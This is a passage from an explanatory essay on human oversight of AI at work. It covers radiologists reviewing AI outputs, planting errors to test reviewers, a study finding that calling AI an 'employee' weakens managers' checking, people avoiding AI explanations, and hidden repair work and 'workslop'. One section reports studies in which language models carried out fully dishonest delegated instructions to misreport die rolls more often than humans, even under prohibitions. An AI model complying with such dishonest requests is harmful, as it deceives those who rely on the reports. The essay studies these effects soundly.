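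Green proposes that before an agency buys an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and publish both for democratic review and approval. This would be slow, and most of Green's evidence comes from systems that predict something about a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer can't look up the right answer. Oversight can sometimes help even there. In an evaluation Green cites of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But asking for evidence that the checking works seems reasonable in any setting, and organisations rarely have it.

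### Radiologists with a strong AI

Radiology is a good place to look for that evidence because the reviewers are highly trained and used to signing their names to a judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each case, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

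On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They did take the predictions into account, as their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, and they took 4% longer. Giving them the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses canceled out. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

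Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. In the model, a radiologist multiplies the odds from her own estimate by a factor for what the AI adds. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated its prediction as an independent second opinion, although it came partly from the same features of the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how these errors combine. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, or 20%. The AI reports a high probability. If its report were independent evidence, it would multiply her odds by 4. But the report is based mostly on the same shadow, so it should multiply them by only 1.5, which gives 27%. If she treats the AI as independent, she gets 50%. If she also trusts it less than she should and multiplies by 2, she gets 33%. That estimate is still too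 high, even though she gave the AI less weight than an independent report would deserve.

According to the study, if radiologists can't correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. That conflicts with the standard arrangement, in which a person looks at the AI's output and signs.

This evidence is limited because the AI was an image classifier from 2019, well behind current systems, and the gold standard was expert opinion rather than a known diagnosis. The radiologists also estimated probabilities for past patients, though they did about as well as the doctors who originally read the scans. A stronger AI would make it harder for a radiologist to improve on its results by checking them, unless she has information about the patient that the AI lacks.

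Some radiologists did benefit. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using 15 diagnostic findings instead of the two broad ones in the main analysis. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. The radiologists who gained more tended to be less accurate on their own but better *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. People who know when they are guessing can better judge when to take advice. These are associations, and they lose statistical significance in some subsets of the data, but they suggest that employers choosing reviewers should test both how accurate people are and how well they know their own limits.

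### Where review works

Reviewers check work better when they can look up the answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for cases in which a court may rule for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. Many of these cases concern debts, and a reviewer has to confirm, for example, that the company suing can show how it came to own the debt. The assistant cites the documents behind its findings. People who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster than people who worked without it. For one class of major errors, the share of faulty filings they correctly rejected was 33 percentage points higher.

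The assistant here puts the sentence from the lease next to the rent figure, which is what the warehouse memo needed. The reviewer can read the passage instead of guessing how far to trust the software. That suits a question such as whether a signature is present. It would help less with a radiologist's faint shadow or a programmer's design choice, where the reviewer can already see the source and the difficulty is interpreting it.

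Reviewers with room to improve can benefit from AI even when they have no source to look up. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited chest X-ray reports drafted by an AI system, while others wrote their own reports on the same patients. Experts scored the AI-assisted reports slightly higher (4.27 against 4.09), and the assisted group took 119 seconds per report instead of 147. This fits Martin's finding that less accurate doctors gain more, but higher average scores don't show that the juniors would notice a bad draft.

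Evidence from everyday practice is scarcer. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most oversight research either uses artificial checking tasks or has no data. But in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study covers more than 100,000 scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, the time per diagnosis stayed stable, and patient deaths didn't change.

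The hospital's falling rate of disagreement could mean that doctors have learned the AI is usually right and waste less time disagreeing with it. It could also mean that review is becoming a formality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists such a fall as a possible sign that reviewers are giving in. The mortality figures are reassuring, but they are a crude measure because most missed clots won't kill the patient. The overrides don't settle the question either. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found and the patient had another scan within 30 days, 54% of those later scans showed no clot according to both the doctor and the AI. The doctor may have been wrong the first time, or the treatment may have worked.

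Planting errors is a more direct way to find out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the approval queue and comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. For the team with 60 changes a day, this would measure the share of faults a person can find in six minutes, which its choice depends on. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some faults are planted ought to reduce that problem, and looking for them gives reviewers practice they would not get with a reliable system. *Risks and Controls* also suggests having people make some decisions themselves, so that they stay able to judge the others.

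If reviewers check only the work that an AI system flags, they miss the errors it doesn't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. It compared reviewing only flagged cases with reviewing those and also doing ordinary checks on some of the rest. When the AI caught fewer errors than the main scenario assumes, flag-only review brought 17 jurisdictions to their target and the combination brought 25. Even when the AI caught every error it was able to detect, the figures were 21 and 27, because it could not detect some kinds of error. Under the combination, flagged cases still get no second review, so any error that the first reviewer fails to fix remains.

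Partial checking can be nearly as accurate as full checking. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested how closely an AI model could match human reviewers' scores on a scale of 1 to 10. When asked directly for a score, the model was off by 1.87 points on average. Statistical correction reduced the error to about 0.7, and having people judge all ten aspects under review reduced it to less than 0.5. Having people judge only two or three aspects worked nearly as well. The choice of aspects mattered, and choosing those where the method expected people to disagree most with the AI worked less well than a simpler rule.

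The team with 60 changes a day could combine these ideas. Suppose ten of the changes touch payments or customers' data, and reading those properly takes 200 of the 360 minutes available. In the other 160 minutes, the reviewers can read eight changes drawn at random from the remaining 50. If one in ten of the 50 is faulty, they will find about four faults a week this way, so they would soon notice if the rate doubled. The last 42 changes go live on automated tests alone, and the log records that nobody read them. If one of them fails, the person who decided that this much review was enough should answer for it.

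If a team's manager counts approved changes per day, reviewers will find it hard to spend 20 minutes on any of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody review work whose approval benefits them.

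## How AI changes people's own sense of responsibility

A reviewer who has the time, the documents and the power to refuse may still not check the work carefully if it doesn't feel like hers. The kinds of responsibility in the memo case concern what other people can hold against the analyst. The philosopher Hans Jonas also described a *sense of responsibility*, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* explains as thinking critically about the purpose and possible consequences of one's actions, for others as well as oneself. An analyst with that sense opens the lease even when no rule requires it.

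### A spreadsheet called Steve

People tend to examine a decision more carefully when they expect someone to judge it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) take this point from a 1999 review of accountability research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. They also suspect that it matters whether AI is labeled a tool or a subordinate. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool is checking her own work, but if a subordinate drafts it, she is supervising, and mistakes seem to belong to whoever made them.

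In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles, who teaches at Boston University, illustrates this change with a spreadsheet. People normally think an error they find in a spreadsheet is their own, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe that "Steve made a mistake".

This is close to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels or does less because others are involved. It happened with the warehouse memo, when the analyst and her manager each counted on the other to check the rent. Relying on a careful colleague is often reasonable, because offices depend on delegation and the colleague has a reputation to protect. An AI system has no such reason to be careful, so a manager who relaxes because "Steve" is handling the work lacks that protection. Wiles and colleagues call the gap between who seems responsible and who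 can actually be held responsible an *accountability wedge*. One manager they interviewed said that nobody would penalise the AI for a mistake, but "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

Some companies give software names and job titles. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on an organisation chart or something similar. An executive at a logistics company described an agent with a job description and performance targets. The same software can be presented as an employee or as a tool that a person operates, so the researchers could change the label without changing the work.

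### Three labels on the same documents

In January 2026, 857 of the managers came back for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's chart. A third group read much the same about Alex, a human who had recently joined the company.

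The main measure of checking, F1, combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that were right. If the documents contain 20 errors and she flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly, she has caught 40% of the errors, 67% of her flags are right, and her F1 score is 0.5. Missed errors and incorrect flags both lower the score.

Afterwards the managers said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents too, and divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system, their leadership and others.

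Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers then separated managers whose firms already list AI agents on a chart from the rest. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the result with the "AI tool" label, and the second is that result plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label.

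| | All managers | Firms without AI on the chart | Firms with AI on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking score (F1, out of 100) | 48 → 48 | 49 → 50 | 44 → 37 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 46% → 48% | 45% → 42% | 50% → 72% |
| Accountability points for the manager | 59 → 58 | 62 → 62 | 51 → 42 |
| Accountability points for the AI | 14 → 17 | 12 → 14 | 19 → 27 |

The effects appear only in the last column, which covers firms with AI on the chart. There, the employee label cut the checking score by 7 points (about 16%), and requests for further review rose by 22 points (44%). Managers also moved about 9 points of accountability away from themselves and gave about 8 more to the AI. The label "human employee" did not make managers in these firms check less.

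Wiles and colleagues expected a result like this. A manager who sees AI agents on the organization chart every day may take ALEX-3 seriously, while to a manager whose company has no AI employees, it is just a fiction in a survey. This explanation is plausible, but the result needs more caution than it has usually received.

The group with AI on the chart is small. If it was 23% of the 813, it had about 190 people, or some 60 for each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but not the charts, and the firms with AI on the chart are larger and more often in technology. Their managers also scored lower and claimed less accountability even when the drafts came from a "tool". Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or firm size could explain the pattern, and none of them did. Workplaces where people already feel less ownership of their work might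 still be more inclined to put AI on the chart.

It is also unclear how firmly the researchers had committed to this comparison in advance. They asked about charts before the experiment, which counts in their favour. But the public part of the registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the outcomes but not the split by chart, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public. With several outcomes and several ways to divide the sample, some differences will turn up by chance.

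The gap between the two kinds of firm is statistically significant at the 1% level for requests for review, at the 5% level for the checking score, and at only the 10% level for the accountability points. The evidence that the label changes how responsible people feel is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changes what they do.

### How 16% became 18%

The March 2026 draft has the word "preliminary" on its first page. HCAMag describes a July version with a slightly different title, the same 16% figure, and the same finding that the label barely affected most managers.

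The best-known figure is that managers identified 18% fewer errors, rather than 16%. It appears in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary by BCG, the consulting firm where three of the researchers work. Those three and their BCG colleague Lisa Krayer also wrote about the study in *Harvard Business Review*. The most likely explanation is that 16% refers to the F1 score and 18% to the share of errors caught. In the draft, managers in firms with AI on the chart caught about 37% of the errors under the tool label and 7 percentage points fewer under the employee label, a fall of roughly 19%. A small revision to the data or the method could turn that into 18%.

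The bigger problem is that the 18% is usually reported without saying that it applies only to a subgroup. BCG's summary attributes it to a study of more than 1,200 managers, as if the label had affected all of them. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O'Donnell, 2026), a column for *MIT Technology Review*, gives the 18% and the 44% without this condition too. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), a *Fortune* article, also leaves out both the null result and the subgroup. It adds that managers with an AI employee worried 7% more about AI replacing them, but in the March draft the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass), written for an MIT research initiative, does report that the overall differences were too small to be significant.

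### Passing the buck, or asking for help

Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the extra requests for review amount to "passing the buck", though the experiment's results could also have a more charitable explanation.

When asking for another reviewer had no consequences, 98% of the managers with the tool label wanted one. The researchers therefore gave managers who asked three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and took three away if they had caught more. In firms with AI on the org chart, managers caught only 37% of the errors on average even under the tool label, so most of them should have asked. The employee label made managers check less well but ask for help more often, and it raised the share who made the right choice about asking by about 17 points.

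A second reviewer can also raise the total number of errors caught, even if the first becomes less careful. Suppose the first manager catches 30% of the errors instead of 37%, and a second person independently catches 30% too. Together they find 51%. The pair would do no better than the original 37% only if each person's rate fell to about 21%. Real pairs will find fewer than 51%, because some errors are hard for everyone and because the second person may relax on hearing that a manager has already checked the documents, which would be diffusion of responsibility again. The second review also takes up a colleague's afternoon.

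Kropp is right about the cost, but discouraging requests for review would probably let more errors through. An organisation would do better to find out why the first check got worse.

### Not wanting to know

People can also avoid feeling responsible by not finding out what they are responsible for. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this by having participants act as loan officers for a private US lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. An AI system rated one unemployed borrower a low risk and another a high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

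*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a registered plan, called for 2,500 online participants in the main experiment. Half would receive a payment that didn't depend on loan outcomes, and the other half a bonus tied to repayment, which would give them a reason to follow the AI. Most participants would be able to choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating. Some of them would also see a hint that the AI might be using the borrowers' race and gender.

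In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk ratings of borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants with a bonus tied to repayment were more likely than the others to look at the rating and less likely to look at the explanation. When the experiment drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. Those who learned that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override it, so reading the explanation could lose them money as well as make them uncomfortable.

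Chan's best evidence that people were avoiding the moral problem, and not just extra reading, is that the gap between the two payment groups nearly vanished in a version that replaced race and gender with a meaningless detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The effect "disappeared" under such conditions according to an earlier abstract, reprinted in the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), but "faded" according to the current one.

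But more than half the participants didn't look at the explanation, and the bonus accounts for only about 10 points of that, so most of them must have had other reasons. Chan's second experiment suggests one that doesn't involve guilt. Participants judged a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Then they learned for free that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they now knew to distrust the label if it was based on the gap. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experiment included a walkthrough of this reasoning.

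A company that gives its staff explanations therefore can't assume that they will read them. Training might help staff who skip explanations because they don't see the use of them, but it won't do much for those whose bonuses depend on not reading them.

Chan's participants also had nobody to answer to. The American bankers who had to explain refusals wanted reasons badly, because the customer was sitting in front of them. If expecting questions makes people more careful, avoidance should be worst in a one-off online task with no questions afterwards.

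### Telling the machine what to aim for

Chan's participants could avoid knowing what the AI had done, and people who give instructions to an AI system can also avoid saying what they want it to do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies of this with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying.

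When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules, such as which number to report when the die showed a one, about 75% stayed honest. When they delegated by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% asked for full honesty. People who turned the dial towards profit never had to type a lie, although they could probably guess what the machine would do.

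Köbis and colleagues measured how much people cheated, not how responsible they felt, so it is an inference that the dial made people feel less responsible. The inference is reasonable, since the money was the same in each case and the main change was how precisely people had to spell out the lie. The explanation isn't specific to AI, since managers have long set sales targets without asking how their staff would meet them. In the experiments that used written instructions, people didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

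Large language models, the kind of AI behind today's assistants, were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human subordinate may refuse a dishonest request or ask for it in writing, which returns some of the responsibility to the boss who was trying to avoid it. Explicit prohibitions in the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

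### When people hold on to responsibility

Participants' own answers in these experiments suggest that people don't drop responsibility as soon as a machine is involved. In the experiment on labels, managers kept about 59 of the 100 accountability points for themselves when an AI tool had drafted the documents, 58 when an AI employee had, and 56 when a human had.

Most of the points that went to the AI came out of the team's share. "My team" received about 33 points when a human drafted the work, 21 when an AI tool did, and 19 when an AI employee did. So the typical manager assigned the AI some of the accountability that would otherwise fall on a colleague. This is still a problem, because the colleague can answer questions and the AI can't, but it is different from managers disowning their work. The employee label greatly reduced the manager's own share only in firms with AI on the org chart.

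Interviews support the same conclusion. The Microsoft product manager still felt accountable for the newsletter, and the doctors considered the diagnosis theirs. Wiles would probably read an AI-drafted email before sending it because "it has my name at the bottom".

It is less clear that feeling responsible makes people check. *MIT Sloan Management Review* reports a study of people's willingness to retake control of a self-driving car. Overall, participants said they accepted responsibility when operating one. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over, and their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to.

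The managers' survey has a similar mismatch. In firms with AI on the organization chart, 66% said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere. Yet labeling AI an employee made checking worse in the firms with AI on the chart.

In firms with fewer than 1,000 staff, labeling the AI an employee moved about 5 or 6 points of accountability to it, and managers there checked just as well as before. Wiles and colleagues made this comparison as a side analysis and the result may be noise, but it fits the idea that people can blame the software a little and still do their jobs.

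An employer will therefore learn little by asking staff whether they take responsibility for AI-assisted work, because most will sincerely say yes. The experiment tested this better by planting errors in documents. Even managers who kept most of the accountability for themselves missed more than half of the errors.

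## The unseen work of checking, repairing and coordinating

In a real office, the errors those managers missed would have reached a colleague, who would have fixed the wrong figure or used it and dealt with the results later. Company records would probably not show that work. Job descriptions rarely mention fixing other people's documents, and a company that wants to know how much time AI saves usually asks the person who wrote the draft. *Hidden work* is the checking, repair, explanation and coordination that a task needs but job descriptions and productivity figures leave out.

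### Fitting tasks together

Sociologists described this kind of work long before AI. In the 1980s Anselm Strauss, who studied hospitals, used the term *articulation work* for fitting separate tasks together so that the larger job can go ahead. In a hospital, someone has to make sure that the blood test comes back before the operation and that the surgeon sees it. Besides writing the memo, the analyst in the warehouse case has to find out whether the lease on the shared drive is the latest version, get the running costs from another team, and reach her manager before the committee meets.

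AI tools need articulation work too. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a paper about scholars who work with AI, cites a study of academics who used generative AI repeatedly. The academics kept having to split up tasks, monitor the output and adapt their habits to the system's limits.

Strauss and Susan Leigh Star argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that whether work is visible depends on who is looking and what they count as work. People may see the result but not the worker, as with a cleaner in a private house, or see the worker but not the work, as with a nurse who spends half an hour calming a patient and has nowhere on the chart to record it. Managers who see only indicators, such as documents finished or calls answered, may come to treat the indicators as the work. Star and Strauss didn't think recording everything would solve the problem. A nurse who logs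 each conversation may get credit for it, but she also has more paperwork, and a supervisor can now count the conversations and cut them.

The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin explained who ends up with the extra work in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988). CSCW, or computer-supported cooperative work, is the study of software that groups use. His best-known example is a shared calendar that finds a free slot for a meeting. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but the software works only if everyone else keeps an electronic calendar up to date. People who never call meetings get extra work and no benefit, so they don't bother, and the software fails.

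People could make the calendar fail by ignoring it, because it depended on everyone's cooperation. An AI assistant doesn't fail this way because it depends only on the sender's cooperation, and by the time a colleague sees the draft, it is already in her inbox. A tool that benefits one person and makes work for another can therefore stay in use for a long time.

### Where the saved hours go

Suppose an operations manager has to write a report comparing five suppliers, which would take him three and a half hours on his own. He has an AI assistant draft twelve pages, tidies them up and sends the report to six colleagues after half an hour, saving himself three hours.

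If he had written the report himself, his colleagues could have assumed that he had at least looked at every price in it. Now they can't tell which figures he looked at. One of them thinks a delivery time seems too short, checks the supplier's website, finds the time is wrong, and starts to wonder about the other figures. If each of his six colleagues spends 40 minutes more on this report than on one he wrote himself, together they lose four hours, one more than he saved by using AI.

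Then the company surveys its staff about AI. The manager truthfully reports saving three hours. The company doesn't ask the six colleagues about the time they lost, and they would probably think of it as reading reports anyway. The company records a gain of three hours from a document that took one more hour of staff time than it saved.

The result depends heavily on the number of readers and on whether the manager checks the figures first. With four readers, the extra reading takes two hours and 40 minutes, and the company saves 20 minutes overall. With six, it also saves time if the manager spends an hour checking and this cuts the extra reading to ten minutes each. He then saves two hours, and the readers lose one in total. His check replaces six separate ones, which helps explain why colleagues expect senders to check before sharing.

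Checking can take a long time because it has no natural end. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, reports an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech. People generally know when something they are making is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, and so has to decide when to stop. Whether AI is worth the trouble also depends on how much time the sender saves and how many people have to check, so Wilkins's conclusion that it is more trouble than it's worth doesn't follow.

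Even a good AI document takes effort to absorb. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 online participants prepared for a humanitarian negotiation using 15 case documents. One group had no AI, another had a chatbot, a third received a finished AI analysis in a framework that professional negotiators use, and a fourth built up the same framework step by step by talking to the AI. The two framework groups prepared about equally thoroughly, and better than the chatbot group, but the people who received the finished analysis found the work more effortful than those who built it up themselves. The operations manager's colleagues are in a similar position, since they receive twelve finished pages they had no part in producing.

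### What the workslop surveys measured

In September 2025, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues named this problem in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*. They defined *workslop* as AI-generated content that passes for good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Gizmodo quotes them as saying that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver".

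Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* draws on a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. The researchers defined workslop for respondents without using the word. Of those who answered, 40% had received such work in the past month, and they reported spending an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each instance. The researchers used this time and respondents' salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month.

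BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* gives $186 as the monthly cost per employee, but BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* applies that figure only to the 40% of employees who receive workslop. For a company of 10,000 people, the cost is therefore 4,000 × $186 × 12, or $8.9 million a year, which BetterUp rounds to $9 million. That averages about $74 a month per employee across the whole staff.

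BetterUp also estimates that 15.4% of all the work people receive is workslop, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Someone who receives five pieces of work a day gets about 100 a month, so about 15 would be workslop. At nearly two hours each, these would take her about 30 hours, but $186 pays for only three to five hours at typical office wages. Perhaps people based their time estimates on a memorably bad case and skim most workslop.

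The survey relies on what recipients remember and on their guesses about whether a colleague used AI. It has no figure from before AI for comparison, and Axios points out that employees were producing poor memos and slide decks long before then. The researchers also didn't compare the time recipients lost with the time senders saved. The survey is good evidence that many people resent work they get from colleagues, but it can't establish the claim in the article's title that AI is destroying productivity.

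BetterUp has a commercial interest in the answer too. In its summary, the company writes that trust within a team "reduces workslop by 61%", and then presents its own platform as a way to develop such qualities. A survey can show that people in trusting teams report less workslop, but not that a team will produce less of it after coaching. In a follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) blame management instead of the technology. They may be right, since 41% of employees in the first survey said their leaders encouraged AI use without explaining how or why. But Alexi Robichaux runs BetterUp, and companies that blame their management are more likely to buy coaching.

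Later surveys found the problem similarly common. *Workslop*, a paper on 962 American desk workers, reports that 38% had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, less than two incidents would take at the first survey's average. Its percentages are so close to the first survey's that it may report the same survey with some responses removed. In an April 2026 survey by Founder Reports, carried by the radio station Q92.3, 45% of 2,078 employed Americans had at some point fixed or redone a coworker's work that they thought relied too heavily on AI, but only 7% did so regularly.

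ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports a much larger figure, 4.5 hours a week. It comes from a survey by the software company Zapier and covers time spent correcting any AI output, including output people generated themselves, so it doesn't measure what colleagues pass on to each other. In the same survey, 92% said AI made them more productive. Both can be true, because someone can spend half a day fixing drafts and still finish sooner than if she had written them herself.

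None of these researchers timed anyone, so a company could get a better measure by having both the senders and recipients of a sample of documents record their time.

### Nurses who made an alert usable

Surveys miss much of the hidden work, because people often don't think of it as a separate activity. Madeleine Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins found a good example by talking to hospital staff for *Repairing Innovation* (2020), their study of Sepsis Watch. This system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina estimates which emergency patients are at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Specialist nurses watched the risk scores on an iPad and phoned the emergency doctor when a patient's score was high.

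When a nurse called about a patient the system had flagged, the doctor was busy, hadn't asked for the call and outranked the nurse. He might also want to know the reason for the flag, which the system didn't provide. So the nurses learned to read the patient's chart before calling, choose a good moment, and word the news so they didn't seem to be telling a doctor what to diagnose.

Elish and Watkins call this *repair work*. Doctors usually diagnose and nurses act on the diagnosis. The alert disrupted that arrangement, and the nurses repaired it with each call. Like the bankers, the nurses were passing on a machine's result, but they also had to persuade the doctors, who could ignore it.

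This was a qualitative study of one hospital, so it can't show how much time the calls took or how many patients would have gone untreated without them. A hospital that looked only at alerts and treatments would credit any improvement to the model. If it then copied the software to another site without the nurses, it might not understand why the results were different.

### Keeping the AI in its place

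The nurses were fitting a system into a hierarchy, whereas staff at advertising agencies keep having to work out what the AI's job is. In 2024, Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed 17 people at 12 creative agencies in the US and Canada, with between 50 and more than 75,000 employees each.

People usually began by giving the AI a role. One art director told ChatGPT to act as a 35-year-old professional writer in the pharmaceutical field, and gave it the background reading he would give a human writer. A researcher, who admitted to micromanaging, treated it like a "really underpaid year one management consulting analyst" and made it go through customer comments line by line.

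Then the role stops fitting and they have to adjust it. When another art director asked for new versions of an image with cotton flowers, the flowers came out as "sludge". She found that the software could handle shadows and small tears in an image but not the flowers, and she learned which words in a request lead to which errors. A creative director has the AI play the client and then the consumer, because the two want different things, and combines the best phrases himself. A copywriter working for a grocery chain had to reshape a case study because the chain's lawyers would object to almost anything specific.

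A client who buys a tagline sees none of this work, though some of it isn't new. A junior copywriter also needs a brief, corrections and a warning about the lawyers. She needs less of this help by her sixth month, whereas people using the AI tools of 2024 often had to explain the same things again for the next job. Saved instructions and longer memory have probably reduced the repetition since then. They help less with mistakes like the flowers, because someone still has to look at the picture and decide that it's wrong.

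### Making a draft fit to send

Workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria had to do a different kind of repair. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 21 businesses between July and October 2023. Twelve were owners or founders, and most dealt with clients directly. The interviewees liked the speed of generative AI. A financial consultant said that work which used to take two hours now took 30 or 40 minutes.

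Drafting was rarely the hard part. Before a draft could go to a client, someone had to be able to defend it, and Abdulhamid and colleagues call the work of getting it to that point *release work*. A sales and marketing lead clicked on the sources an AI assistant had cited and found that the pages didn't exist. The answer itself seemed right, so the lead had to search for real sources to support it. At a law firm, a librarian checks with the official Gazette and the government printers whether Parliament has changed a law, and a partner tells staff to go back to the statutes.

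The law firm's checking is articulation work because several people have to coordinate. Release work isn't always articulation work, since one person can do it alone. For example, a consultant might check an answer by herself before sending it to a client who will hold her to it. Her checking is easy to overlook, partly because nobody else takes part and the client sees only the finished document.

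Much of the repair work was needed because the tools were poorly suited to Kenya. Lawyers got "Americanised" answers, and the software missed a scanned Kenyan case that changes how courts read a statute. The head of an outdoor recreation company asked for a picture of a Black hiker and got a man with a Black face and "white man's hair", and a picture of a Kenyan landscape had snow in it. He gave up on a voice tool after paying for one month because it couldn't pronounce local names.

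The same subscription therefore saved less time in Nairobi than it would have in New York, because the Kenyan user had more to repair. The size of the difference is unknown, because the researchers interviewed people instead of measuring their work. They also chose people who already used AI at least three times a week, and the interviews took place within a year of ChatGPT's release. Current models search the web and handle far more languages, so some of these failures will be rarer now. But a lawyer who sends a client advice must still be able to show which statute supports it.

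### Who does the hidden work and who gets credit for it

Employers mostly look at the result rather than how people reach it, so they can miss this work. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) argues that even before AI, workplaces treated the finished document as a stand-in for the labour that produced it, and that AI makes this labour even harder to see. An analyst who spends an hour checking a report and finds nothing wrong just looks slower than one who didn't check.

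Repair work is easier to see when freelancers do it. Fortune (2025) reports that companies hire them, often at premium rates, to clean up AI-generated work, and *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) cites freelance marketplace data showing rising demand for such jobs. Freelancers invoice for their repairs, so the company can decide whether the original draft was worth having, but when an employee does the same work, its cost is included in her salary and not listed separately.

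Rank affects who can refuse workslop. It mostly passes between peers, but 18% goes from staff to their managers and 16% comes from people higher up, according to Fortune's report on the BetterUp survey. A manager can send back a poor report, but an assistant who receives one from her will probably just fix it.

Sometimes the people doing the extra work are the ones who wanted the AI. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) is an insider's account of getting a generative AI project to work inside an organisation. Much of the effort went into calming colleagues' worries and dealing with a manager who seemed to be protecting his authority. Bureaucracy once delayed the project for months, until a senior academic stepped in. A project plan would be unlikely to mention this kind of work. The account gives only one side of a dispute, though, and the manager might say he was doing his job.

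Qin and Cheon (2026) argue in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* that research on cooperative work has mostly studied how workers coordinate with each other, and much less their relation to the employers who profit from what they do. In the supplier example, looking only at the workers makes the operations manager seem a thoughtless colleague. But the company may have pushed him to use AI, counted his three hours as a success, and got his colleagues' four hours free if they stayed late to make them up. In that case, it would have little reason to find out about their extra work.

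### When there is less to coordinate

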